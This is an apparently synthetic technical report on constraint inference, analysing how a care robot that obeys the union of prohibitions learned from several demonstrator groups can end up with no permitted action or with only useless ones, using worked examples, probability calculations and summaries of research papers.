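# Infeasibility and Paralysis When an Agent Obeys Every Prohibition Learned from Many Groups

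## The problem and the terms needed to state it

An agent that works among people can learn what they forbid from what they do and from what they could have done but did not, which researchers call *constraint inference*. People in a care home or on a busy road usually follow more than one set of customs, so the agent needs a way to combine what it learns from each group. The most cautious way is the *union of prohibitions*, which forbids an act if at least one group forbids it. An agent that follows this rule can end up with no permitted course of action, or with none that gets anything done.

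In an invented example, a robot in a care home brings a meal to a resident's door, where it can knock and enter, enter silently, leave the tray on the floor, call the resident out, or wait. It has watched three *demonstrator groups*. A demonstrator group is a set of people whose recorded behaviour the agent takes to follow the same prohibitions. Group A are day staff who never enter silently, because they dislike startling anyone, and never leave the tray, because they dislike food on the floor. Group B work at night and never knock or call, because either would wake people along the corridor. Group C look after residents who must eat soon after their medication, so they never wait. The robot treats each of these avoided actions as prohibited.

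| Action at the door | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock and enter | | forbidden | |
| Enter silently | forbidden | | |
| Leave the tray on the floor | forbidden | | |
| Call the resident out | | forbidden | |
| Wait | | | forbidden |

Taken alone, groups A and B each leave the robot three actions, and C leaves four. A robot that obeys A and C can knock or call, and one that obeys B and C can enter silently or set the tray down. A robot that obeys A and B can only wait, so the resident does not eat. This is *paralysis*: at least one way of acting satisfies every constraint, but none of those ways accomplishes any part of the task. Adding C rules out waiting too, and the result is *infeasibility*, where no action satisfies every constraint. Removing any one of the three groups makes at least one action available again.

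*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a setting close to this one. Its motivating example is a care robot that has to pick up unwritten expectations from the people around it, such as where to walk without disturbing residents. The benchmark places a newcomer in a simulated community with one hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm from what others do and from the public sanctions that follow violations, and then carries out tasks without further correction. The best language model tested finished the task with no violation in 55.3% of test episodes. Everyone in a NormGym community is subject to the same norm, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can combine norms from several communities.

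### States, actions and policies

We need a model of the robot's decisions to say exactly when it has no permitted option left. The usual one is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build it from a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. They also include a reward and a list of features for each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

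In the care home, "at the door with the tray" is a state. Knocking and entering leads from it, with high probability, to a state in which the resident has the meal, and a designer might attach a reward of 1 to that step and 0 to everything else. Waiting leads straight back to the door. An action of that kind, which leaves the agent's situation unchanged, is a *null action*. (If the model tracks the temperature of the soup, waiting stops being null.)

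A *policy* fixes how the agent acts: for every state, it gives a probability to each available action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. A robot with no rules to keep would compare its five actions by this measure alone.

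### Prohibitions and the permitted set

Scobee and Sastry define a constraint as a set of state-action pairs that must not occur, and this report uses the same definition for a *prohibition*. Group A's prohibition at the door contains two pairs, one for entering silently and one for leaving the tray. A prohibition can also cover every pair that shares a state (never be in the medicine store), every pair that shares an action (never enter silently, at any door), or every pair with some feature, such as noise above a given level.

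Imposing a prohibition means striking out actions. If $F$ is the prohibition and $\mathrm{Act}(s)$ the set of actions available in state $s$, the agent keeps

$$\mathrm{Act}_F(s) = \mathrm{Act}(s) \setminus \{a : (s,a)\in F\}.$$

This remainder is the *permitted set* at $s$. The term also covers policies, and a policy belongs to the permitted set if it has no chance of ever performing a pair in $F$.

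The prohibitions can leave a state with no permitted action, which Scobee and Sastry call an empty state. They rule out every trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) that visits one. When each action has only one possible outcome, they also forbid any action that leads to an empty state, and they repeat this step until nothing more changes. Under all three groups' prohibitions, the resident's door is an empty state, so rolling up to it is also forbidden. The robot still has a permitted policy if it can spend its shift elsewhere, but not if it starts at the door.

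A forbidden action is different from an impossible one, but observed behaviour may not show which is which. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car on a road with a speed limit of 100 km/h and an engine that cannot accelerate faster than 4 m/s². Recordings of the car driven lawfully show it exceeding neither limit, and their definition of a constraint covers both. Li and colleagues separate the two in NormGym, where an agent can still make a move that violates the norm, and a sanction follows. The distinction matters for the robot at the resident's door because its five actions are all it can do. Even if all five are forbidden, it will still do one of them. It cannot comply by standing still, because that is the action group C forbids. The robot will therefore violate some group's prohibition, and if the designer has not chosen which one, incidental details of the software will determine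 it.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

An *obligation* is something the agent must do, a *prohibition* is an obligation not to do something, and a *permission* is the absence of a prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives these as the traditional definitions in deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission.

The traditional scheme presupposes that an agent never has both an obligation to do something and an obligation not to do it. This fails in the care home, where groups A and B between them forbid four of the five actions, all except waiting. Standard deontic logic combines separate obligations into one, so the robot is obliged to refrain from all four. Because it must do one of the five, it is therefore obliged to wait. But group C obliges it not to wait. Early deontic logics assumed that such conflicts could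 not happen, and according to the encyclopedia's entry, whether to accept that assumption is one of the most fundamental divisions between systems. The assumption may be a fair ideal for a single careful legislator, but nothing makes it hold for rules gathered from groups that never consulted each other.

Deliberately written rules run into the same trouble. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) examines a small rulebook for a prototype assistive-care robot that tells its user when it is time to eat and calls for help in an emergency. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another forbids it to call for four minutes after a fall unless the fallen person assents. If the alarm sounds one minute after the fall and the person has not assented, the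 robot must call by the third minute after the fall but may not call until the fourth. The paper suggests cutting the ban to one minute.

Checking the rules two at a time reveals that clash. Calinescu and colleagues also describe checking the whole ruleset against the robot's purpose, which reveals a defect they call over-restrictiveness. An unconscious person cannot assent, so under the second rule the robot can never summon help for someone who lies unresponsive on the floor. The repair limits the ban to responsive people, and the robot then needs a way to tell whether a person is responsive. A search for pairs of groups that together leave the robot no action would find no problem with the three groups at the resident's door, because every pair leaves at least one action.

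Both repairs depend on going back to the people behind the rule to find out what it was meant to protect. A robot that inferred its prohibitions from recordings may have only those recordings and no way to reach the people.

### Budgets for violation

A set of forbidden pairs admits no degrees. The *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) does. The model goes back to Altman's work of 1999, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents it as an ordinary MDP with one extra component that holds the constraints. In the version that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use, constraint $i$ has a cost $c_i(s,a)$ and a threshold $\epsilon_i$, and the agent maximises its reward subject to

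$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The threshold is a *violation budget*. Let $c_i$ be 1 for every pair that group $i$ forbids and 0 for every other pair. The left-hand side is then the expected number of times the agent violates that group's prohibition, with later violations discounted. A budget of zero is equivalent to the outright prohibition, since any nonzero chance of a violation would exceed it. Liu and colleagues call a constraint hard if its budget is zero and soft if its budget is larger.

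A soft constraint limits an average, so it can be satisfied even when a particular action does harm. With a budget of 0.1 for group A, a robot making a single delivery could have a 10% chance of entering silently and startling the resident. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from this problem and proposes a controller that converts the remaining budget into a limit on the next action.

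Budgets also help explain the robot's problem at the door. Each of the five actions violates exactly one group's prohibition, so the expected violations against A, B and C in a single decision add up to 1, whatever probabilities the robot assigns to the actions. If all three budgets are zero, the total would have to be 0, so the robot cannot meet all three.

### Why an added group can only subtract

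Write $F_i(s)$ for the actions that group $i$ forbids in state $s$. With $n$ groups, the union of prohibitions leaves

$$\mathrm{Act}(s)\setminus\big(F_1(s)\cup\dots\cup F_n(s)\big) = \big(\mathrm{Act}(s)\setminus F_1(s)\big)\cap\dots\cap\big(\mathrm{Act}(s)\setminus F_n(s)\big).$$

The two sides agree because an action is outside the union exactly when it is outside every set in it. The actions permitted under a union of prohibitions are therefore the intersection of the groups' permitted sets. Adding a group adds another set to the intersection, which can never make the result larger. The same holds for policies, where those that obey all the groups are the ones in every group's permitted set. The order in which the robot meets the groups makes no difference.

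*Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) contains a lemma that is the counterpart of this identity in optimisation. If each constraint requires some function to be at most zero, then all the constraints are satisfied exactly when the largest of those functions is at most zero. The robot's whole list of prohibitions can therefore be replaced by one cost, the maximum of the groups' costs. Taking the minimum instead would permit whatever at least one group permits, which at the resident's door is all five actions.

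Under the union, evidence that one group permits an action cannot cancel another group's prohibition. Group B's habit of entering silently is direct evidence that some people find silent entry acceptable, but the robot still rules it out because group A avoids it. More data usually help a learner, but here an extra group can only reduce the robot's options or leave them unchanged, even if the robot has understood that group perfectly. Mistakes also accumulate, because if the robot wrongly concludes that a group forbids an action, contrary behaviour by the other groups cannot restore it. Such mistakes are likely, since constraint learning typically ends up forbidding everything that the demonstrator did not do, as Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*.

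### The attraction of obeying everyone

A designer might still choose the union because it appears to offend nobody. Each group that watches the robot sees it follow the group's own rules, and the designer never has to rank the day staff's customs against the night staff's. With two or three groups whose rules concern different things, the union may have almost no drawbacks.

Research on constraint inference has also given designers few chances to notice the danger. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Qiao and colleagues that sorts mixed recordings by type of demonstrator and learns a separate constraint for each type. The resulting policy is conditional on the type, so it follows one set of constraints at a time. Liu and colleagues report that earlier methods for recordings of several agents acting together typically assume that the agents cooperate and that behaviour satisfying one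 agent's constraints does not conflict with what the others do. They list removing that assumption as one of the field's open questions and give the example of heavy traffic, where one car's movement can determine whether the cars around it can keep their distance.

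## How prohibitions are inferred and why they accumulate across groups

Recordings of the day staff show them knocking, calling residents out and waiting. Nobody in the recordings says that silent entry is wrong, so the robot has to infer the prohibition from the absence of silent entries. The staff may object to silent entry, may find it inconvenient, or may have had no reason to do it while someone was recording. Constraint inference tries to identify the objections by estimating how surprising each absence is. It often misclassifies omissions as objections, and these errors add up when the robot combines different groups' lists of prohibitions.

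### Choosing the constraint that best explains the recordings

The method of Scobee and Sastry starts from a *nominal model*, a Markov decision process with actions, outcomes and a reward but without the unknown prohibitions. The reward can be a generic guess, such as "reach the goal quickly", or researchers can learn it from behaviour recorded before the prohibition existed. The method then assumes that people choose noisily among trajectories and favour the more rewarding ones:

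$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}.$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\xi$, and $Z$ is the sum of the same exponentials over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably people pursue the reward. When $\beta$ is zero they act at random, and as it grows they approach perfect optimisers. The formula is exact only when each action has a single possible outcome.

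Suppose that at the resident's door the reward is 2 for entering silently, which is quickest; 1 for knocking, calling or leaving the tray; and 0 for waiting. With $\beta=1$, the nominal model predicts silent entry in 45% of deliveries. If the day staff had no objection to silent entry, the probability of seeing none in twenty recordings would be about 7 in a million.

A prohibition $C$ removes some trajectories from the sum $Z$ and leaves the rewards of the rest alone. If $C$ permits all $N$ recorded trajectories, their joint probability (with $\beta$ absorbed into the reward) is

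$$\frac{e^{R(\xi_1)}\cdots e^{R(\xi_N)}}{Z(C)^N},$$

and if $C$ rules out even one of them, the probability is zero. The numerator doesn't depend on $C$, so the recordings become most probable when $Z(C)$ is as small as possible. The best prohibition is therefore the one that removes the most probable behaviour without ruling out any demonstration. This reasoning treats every candidate prohibition as equally likely before anyone looks at the recordings.

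For group A, which knocks, calls and waits, the calculation runs as follows.

| Action | Nominal model | Silent entry forbidden | Leaving the tray also forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter silently | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Knock and enter | 16% | 30% | 42% |
| Call the resident out | 16% | 30% | 42% |
| Leave the tray on the floor | 16% | 30% | 0 |
| Wait | 6% | 11% | 16% |

The method first forbids silent entry because its absence is the most conspicuous. This raises the predictions for the other actions. Leaving the tray is then the most conspicuous absence, so the method forbids that too.

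The method also needs a limit on how much it forbids. If the candidates include every possible set of state-action pairs, the best-scoring candidate is always the one that forbids everything absent from the recordings, because each additional pair shrinks $Z$. Scobee and Sastry call this the trivial solution. They consider limiting the candidates to a library of plausible constraints, or penalising large ones, and settle on adding one constraint at a time. Each candidate covers a single state, action or feature, and the method adds whichever removes the most remaining probability. After two rounds, this greedy procedure is guaranteed to have removed at least 75% of the probability that the best pair of constraints would remove, and the guaranteed share never drops below about 63%, however many rounds follow.

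The procedure stops when the next constraint would bring the predicted distribution of trajectories closer to the recorded one by less than a set threshold. Scobee and Sastry measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. Since a prohibition changes only $Z$, one that removes a share $p$ of the predicted trajectories lowers the divergence by exactly $-\ln(1-p)$. Their main tests use a threshold of 0.1, so the method accepts a constraint if it removes more than about 9.5% of the trajectories the model currently predicts, and both of group A's prohibitions remove well over that share.

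The method misses Group C's prohibition on waiting at the current threshold. Under the nominal model, waiting occurs in only 6% of deliveries, so ruling it out lowers the divergence by just 0.06. The method would need a lower threshold to find this rule, which protects residents who need to eat after their medication.

Scobee and Sastry's own tests show the same pattern. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the method recovered constraints on features, actions and states, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so hardly any demonstrations would have included that move even if it had been allowed. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that the researchers divided into one-foot-square cells. The method detected the obstacle but marked only some of its cells, along with three free cells. Scobee and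 Sastry note that a lower threshold would have detected more of the obstacle but might also have marked more free cells.

### Why omissions pass for prohibitions

The measure $-\ln(1-p)$ does not include the number of recordings. Scobee and Sastry chose it partly for that reason, since the raw probability of a set of recordings shrinks as the set grows. But the method therefore applies the same test to an absence from five recordings as to an absence from five hundred. In the grid tests, using fewer than ten recordings with a very low threshold produced a close fit to the recordings but a large share of false constraints.

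The method can infer a *false prohibition*, one that the group does not in fact hold. Members of Group A, for example, have no objection to waiting, and the model predicts that under their real prohibitions they wait in 16% of deliveries. The probability that ten recordings contain no waiting is $0.845^{10}$, or about 18%. When that happens, the method forbids waiting because it is absent from the recordings and its predicted share is above 9.5%. With twenty recordings, the probability falls to about 3%.

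This single mistake is serious at the resident's door because waiting is the only action that groups A and B both permit. If the robot believes that group A forbids waiting, it has no action that both groups permit, even before it considers group C.

More recordings do not help if the nominal reward is wrong. Suppose the night staff never knock because their hands are full, and the reward does not account for that. The reward will then fail to explain the absence of knocking, and the method's confidence in a prohibition on knocking will not fall no matter how many recordings are added.

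One response is to infer a prohibition from an omission only when the omitted action would have earned more reward than the expert's own behaviour. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) sorts state-action pairs into three classes. A pair is consistent with the constraint if the expert performs the action. If the expert doesn't, the pair violates the constraint when the action would have earned more reward than the expert's behaviour, and is non-critical otherwise. Non-critical pairs are not added to the constraint, since the aim is to find the smallest set of constraints that explains what the expert did.

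This rule avoids inferring a false prohibition on waiting for group A, because waiting at the door never yields more reward than delivering the meal. For the same reason, it cannot detect group C's real prohibition on waiting. People who pursue the higher reward would deliver the meal anyway, so their behaviour doesn't show whether waiting is prohibited. The robot may later have a task that rewards waiting, and the missed prohibition would then matter.

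Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, apply similar reasoning without being given a model of the environment. Their program learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state, then simulates small departures from each demonstration that would have earned more reward. It treats these departures as examples of forbidden behaviour, so nobody has to break a rule to supply them. In simulated robotic control tasks, Zhang and colleagues report better constraint recovery and safer behaviour than earlier methods that also learn from fixed data. The approach still assumes that demonstrators could not have done better by a small change without breaking a constraint, which is false of, for example, a person who avoids the stairs because of an unrecorded sore knee.

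Both approaches still require a choice between forbidding too much and forbidding too little. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, make this tradeoff the explicit objective of their algorithm, which balances conservatism against a higher likelihood of high-reward trajectories that may contain unsafe steps.

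### Learning one constraint from many tasks

Kim and colleagues instead address the shortage of evidence by combining recordings of different tasks. A person making a sandwich may never go near the sink, so a learner that sees only sandwich-making could conclude that the sink is off limits. Someone washing dishes in the same kitchen uses it constantly. If both people must avoid breaking plates, the combined recordings show that the sink is permitted but still contain no broken plates.

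The method learns constraints through a game between two parts of a program. One part trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint. The other chooses a constraint that penalises the trained policy as much as possible relative to the expert. With a single task, the second part tends to forbid every state that the expert did not visit. This happens because training usually encourages some randomness, so the policy visits every reachable state with some probability, and forbidding a state that the expert never visited penalises the policy but not the expert.

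With $K$ tasks, each task $k$ has its own reward $r^k$, expert policy $\pi_E^k$ and learned policy $\pi^k$, but all of them share the constraint $c$. Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the expected total of $f$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The game is

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K\ge 0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_E^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)-J(\pi^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)\Big],$$

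where the weight $\lambda^k$ sets how heavily violations count against the reward in task $k$. In the algorithm, $c$ can only be a constraint that every task's expert satisfies. An act that any one of the experts needs can therefore not carry a prohibitive cost.

Kim and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the true constraint exactly if it observes as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and each expert would have earned more reward without the constraint. For a care home with 50 locations and five actions, that means 250 experts. They also prove a weaker result that needs far fewer. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, a learner that has seen enough of them will come close to the experts' reward and safety, on average over new tasks. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

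Their first experiments use one task at a time and a simulated four-legged robot, which must either keep its speed below a limit or stay on one side of a line. The learner receives 20 expert trajectories. The table compares its results after ten rounds with those of an earlier method by Chou and colleagues, which looks for trajectories that would have beaten the expert's reward. Kim and colleagues had to adapt that method to long tasks, and the table shows results for the adapted version. All figures are averages over three runs.

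| Constraint | Method | Error in the learned constraint | Reward compared with the expert | Violation cost compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Kim and colleagues | 0.000 | 72 higher | 134 lower |
| Position | Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.311 | 385 lower | 1,958 higher |
| Speed | Kim and colleagues | 0.006 | 47 higher | 22 higher |
| Speed | Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.246 | 28 higher | 135 higher |

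These conditions are favourable because the learner was given the type of constraint (speed or position) and only had to find a linear limit, so it had few opportunities to infer false prohibitions.

A harder test uses a maze with ten goals and two starting points for each. The simulated robot can pass through the walls, but each step inside one counts as a violation. The learner represents the constraint as a neural network and never interacts with the real maze. When trained on the recordings for a single goal, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. With recordings for all ten goals, it approximately recovered the real walls, and its policies matched the experts' reward and violations after one round.

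Kim and colleagues also tried learning ten constraints separately and then combining them by averaging or taking the maximum. Neither method produced a usable maze. Taking the maximum amounts to a union of prohibitions, so the result includes every false wall from the ten partial views.

### Demonstrators with different preferences

The tasks in the maze differ only in where the robot has to go. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the care home because its demonstrators want different things. In its simulated grid, one type of demonstrator likes to cross grass and another likes to cross rocks, but neither may enter water. The learner gets ten trajectories from each type, shuffled and unlabeled.

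The method, called MOCI, alternates between estimating which type produced each trajectory and fitting the preferences of each type. Like Scobee and Sastry's method, it then adds forbidden cells one at a time, as long as each addition makes the full set of trajectories sufficiently more probable. Only cells that no expert of either type visited are candidates. In an illustrated run on a 6-by-6 grid, the method correctly marked the water as forbidden, along with several harmless cells that neither type had happened to cross.

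Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 random sets of demonstrations. On average, MOCI wrongly forbade 2.06% of the permitted cells (its *false positive rate*) and identified 95.5% of the forbidden ones. Its precision was 0.869, so about 13% of the prohibitions it inferred were false. Scobee and Sastry use "false positive rate" to mean the share of inferred prohibitions that are false, so the rates in the two papers are not comparable.

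Sorting the experts by type contributed little to finding the water. When Shah and colleagues set the program to assume a single type, the false positive rate was 2.19% and precision was 0.857, which differed from the results with sorting by far less than the variation between runs. The 20 trajectories helped because the program used them all together, so a cell visited by rock-lovers could not become forbidden just because grass-lovers avoided it. That is sound when everyone is under the same prohibitions, but the method cannot represent a cell that only one type must avoid.

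### Uniting lists and pooling recordings

A robot with recordings from several groups can infer a list of prohibitions from each group and take the union of the lists, or it can pool the recordings and infer a single list. The difference is easiest to see for a learner that forbids everything it has not seen. Kim and colleagues describe one such method, by Lindner and colleagues, which treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and only lets the agent mix trajectories from the demonstrations. Its advantage is that it needs no knowledge of the demonstrators' reward.

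Let $D_i(s)$ be the set of actions that group $i$ demonstrates in state $s$. The learner's list for that group forbids $\mathrm{Act}(s)\setminus D_i(s)$. Uniting the lists leaves

$$D_1(s)\cap D_2(s)\cap\dots\cap D_n(s),$$

the actions that every group performed. With pooled recordings, an action is missing from the data only if no group performed it, so the learner permits

$$D_1(s)\cup D_2(s)\cup\dots\cup D_n(s).$$

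The order of the steps therefore determines whether the same recordings and inference rule produce the smallest or the largest combination of the groups' behaviour. The two results differ greatly in the example of the resident's door.

| Groups watched | Permitted after uniting the lists | Permitted after pooling the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | wait | all five actions |
| A and C | knock, call | all five actions |
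| B and C | enter silently, leave the tray | all five actions |
| A, B and C | none | all five actions |

Pooling the groups' recordings solves the robot's problem but discards the prohibitions it was supposed to learn. Group A objects to silent entry. Once group B's recordings are added, the robot treats silent entry as acceptable and may startle a resident whose carers have always taken care not to. The other four prohibitions are also real, and each is lost in the same way as soon as the robot watches one more group.

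A less extreme learner makes both results more permissive without closing the gap. Scobee and Sastry's method can leave an unseen action permitted, but it never forbids a demonstrated one. It can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it perfectly, so with pooled data one group's ordinary habit cancels another group's prohibition. A single lapse can also cancel a prohibition: one recording of a day nurse who forgot to knock removes the rule against silent entry, even from group A's own list.

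Researchers who expect groups to differ learn separate constraints for each group. Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, note that trucks and cars should keep different distances from the vehicle ahead, and that applying one type's rule to the other could cause serious accidents. Their method sorts whole trajectories by type because different types can behave identically for a few steps. A later section covers these group-specific constraints and rules that require several groups to agree.

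If the program mistakenly merges two groups that hold different prohibitions, it pools their recordings and loses prohibitions. If it mistakenly splits one group in two, each half has fewer recordings and more accidental omissions, so a robot that combines the lists will obey the false prohibitions inferred from both halves. MOCI needs the number of types in advance, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely know this for real data.

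The recordings contain some evidence about which absences are meaningful. Suppose the night staff leave the tray in 30% of deliveries and the day staff never do so in 20 recorded deliveries. If both groups had the same habits, the probability of seeing no instance among the day staff would be about 0.0008, so the robot has good reason to think that the groups differ. If the night staff leave the tray in only 3% of deliveries, day staff with the same habits would show no instance in 20 recordings more than half the time, so the absence is almost no evidence of a difference. Uniting the groups' lists of prohibitions treats both cases alike. Even in the first case, the recordings show only a difference in behaviour, which might come from the layout of the corridor.

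### How false prohibitions add up

Suppose each group's list wrongly forbids a harmless act with probability $q$, and that the groups' errors are independent. An agent that obeys all $n$ lists can perform the act only if none of them forbids it, which has probability $(1-q)^n$. With $q=0.1$, one list leaves 90% of harmless acts available, ten leave about 35%, and twenty leave about 12%. An engineer who checked each list separately would find it 90% accurate on harmless acts and might well approve it.

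The agent is more likely to be blocked when a task needs several acts in a row. The 2.06% error rate from Shah and colleagues' experiment gives a rough guide. A shortest route between opposite corners of a 5-by-5 grid crosses seven intermediate cells. With one group, all seven stay open with probability $0.9794^7$, or about 0.86. With ten groups, the exponent is 70 and the probability falls to about 0.23.

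A robot's chance of reaching the goal may be higher than 0.23, because it may be able to take another route. But a robot that moves in four directions can leave its corner only through two cells and enter the goal only through two others. No group objects to any cell on this grid, yet mistaken prohibitions from ten groups block any given cell with probability 0.19. In at least 7% of cases, no route exists because both cells next to the start or both next to the goal are blocked. With twenty groups, that rises to at least 22%.

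The share of harmless acts that survives depends heavily on whether the groups' mistakes are independent. If every group wrongly forbids the same tenth of these acts, 90% survive however many groups there are. If ten groups each wrongly forbid a different tenth, none survive. In general, the surviving share lies between $\max(0, 1-nq)$ and $1-q$.

Real errors are probably somewhere between independent and identical, since some omissions have a common cause. For example, nobody in any group goes into the boiler room, so all the lists forbid it. Other omissions happen by chance in one group's recordings. The middle column of the next table assumes that the same 5% of harmless acts are missing from every group's recordings, and that each group independently misses enough of the others to bring its total error rate to 10%.

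| Number of groups | Harmless acts left, independent errors | Half of each group's errors common to all | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 72% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 32% | 90% |

Correlation between neighbouring cells helps in a similar way. MOCI never forbids a cell that an expert visited, so its errors tend to cluster in parts of the grid that the demonstrators had no reason to visit. A route that every group has walked always stays open. If the seven cells of a route are always either all forbidden or all allowed, the route stays open after ten groups with probability 0.81 instead of 0.23.

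This is less reassuring for a robot whose task differs from the demonstrators'. The errors that groups share are prohibitions on places and acts that the demonstrators had no use for, but the robot may need them. If its charging point is in the boiler room, the first group's list already keeps the robot from reaching it, and adding more groups' lists makes no difference.

The number of prohibitions also depends strongly on how much data there is per group. Suppose a learner forbids anything it has not seen a group do, and people in every group perform some harmless act in 10% of recordings. If 220 recordings are divided among five groups, with 44 each, there is a 95% chance that the act is not forbidden for any group. With ten groups and 22 recordings each, the chance is 35%. With twenty groups and 11 each, it is about 0.05%. Designers who include more groups without collecting more recordings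 can therefore end up with a robot that is forbidden from almost all such acts.

A moderate number of extra recordings fixes this when acts are common. To keep the same act available with 90% probability, ten groups need 44 recordings each and twenty groups need 50. For an act that appears in 1% of recordings, ten groups need about 450 each. Most of what staff do in an emergency is rare, so a robot that combines the groups' lists of prohibitions is most likely to lose the abilities it would need then.

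All of these figures are calculated from assumed error rates. No published experiment appears to learn prohibitions from separate groups of people, combine them and measure how many actions or policies remain, although an exhaustive search might find one. Kim and colleagues' maze experiment comes closest. It takes the maximum of ten constraints, but the ten data sets came from different tasks in a maze with the same walls, and the paper maps the forbidden cells without counting the routes left open. An experiment on groups would need demonstrators who hold different prohibitions, and researchers would need to know the true prohibitions to tell how much of the lost behaviour the groups object to and how much was ruled out by mistake.

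## Infeasibility and paralysis told apart

The number of actions an agent has left after obeying every group's prohibitions does not show whether it can still do its job. At the resident's door, the prohibitions from groups A and B together allow the robot only to wait. If it could also beep, flash its lights or turn on the spot, and no group prohibited these, it would have four permitted actions, but the resident would still go without food.

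The important quantity is how much the best remaining policy achieves. Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, and $\Pi_F$ the set of policies permitted under the union of prohibitions $F$. Let $V^*$ be the most the agent could earn with no prohibitions, $V_F$ the most it could earn with a policy in $\Pi_F$, and $V_0$ what it would earn by doing nothing. In the door example, the rewards are again 2 for entering silently, 1 for knocking, calling or leaving the tray, and 0 for waiting.

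| Outcome | Condition | Example at the door |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | $V_F=V^*$ | B and C leave silent entry, worth 2 |
| Ordinary loss of reward | $V_0<V_F<V^*$ | A alone leaves knocking or calling, worth 1 |
| Paralysis | $\Pi_F$ is not empty, but $V_F\le V_0$ | A and B leave only waiting, worth 0 |
| Infeasibility | $\Pi_F$ is empty | A, B and C leave nothing |

The benchmark for paralysis is $V_0$ rather than zero because a robot may earn something by standing still, such as a small reward for saving its battery.

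Infeasibility has a counterpart in moral philosophy. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, distinguishes obligation dilemmas, in which more than one action is obligatory, from prohibition dilemmas, in which no feasible action is permissible. He argues that the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas. The robot is in a prohibition dilemma when it must obey all three groups. Under A and B alone it is in no dilemma, because it may wait, and a program that only checks rules for consistency would accept those two groups' rules.

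### When doing nothing guarantees a permitted policy

If the agent has a null action in every state where it might start, and no group forbids that action there, then some policy satisfies every prohibition, however many groups there are and whatever else they forbid.

To prove this, take the policy that always performs the null action. If the agent starts in state $s_0$, the null action leaves it there, so the only pair it ever performs is $(s_0,\text{null})$. No group's prohibition contains that pair, so the union doesn't contain it either. The policy therefore belongs to $\Pi_F$, so $\Pi_F$ is not empty. Since this policy earns $V_0$, $V_F$ must be at least $V_0$. The worst result the prohibitions can produce is $V_F=V_0$, which is paralysis.

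If the condition holds in every state, not only at the start, the agent can stop safely at any time. Many machines have such a safe stop, so their designers may never see an infeasible problem, but they can still see a robot that hardly moves. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues describe this problem in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* for robots that refuse to enter any state from which a collision is inevitable. In a crowd, there are often so many of these states that the robot stops and waits too much. Their planner accepts some probability of collision so that the robot can get through.

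### What removes the guarantee

The simplest exception is a group that forbids waiting, as group C does at the door. Constraint inference can also infer such a ban by mistake if nobody waits in a group's recordings. A designer could restore the guarantee by leaving the null action out of the candidate prohibitions, but this would prevent the agent from learning group C's real rule.

An obligation to act also removes the option of complying by doing nothing. Group C's rule, as the robot infers it, forbids waiting at the door, so a robot that never goes to the door complies. Suppose the staff instead state directly that the resident must have the meal by half past twelve. A designer can express this as a set of forbidden state-action pairs by including the time in the state and forbidding every action in the state "half past twelve, no meal delivered". Waiting is then no longer a null action,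 because it changes the time. If groups A and B rule out every way of delivering the meal, the robot can wait all morning without a violation but cannot avoid one at half past twelve, so the problem is infeasible from the start.

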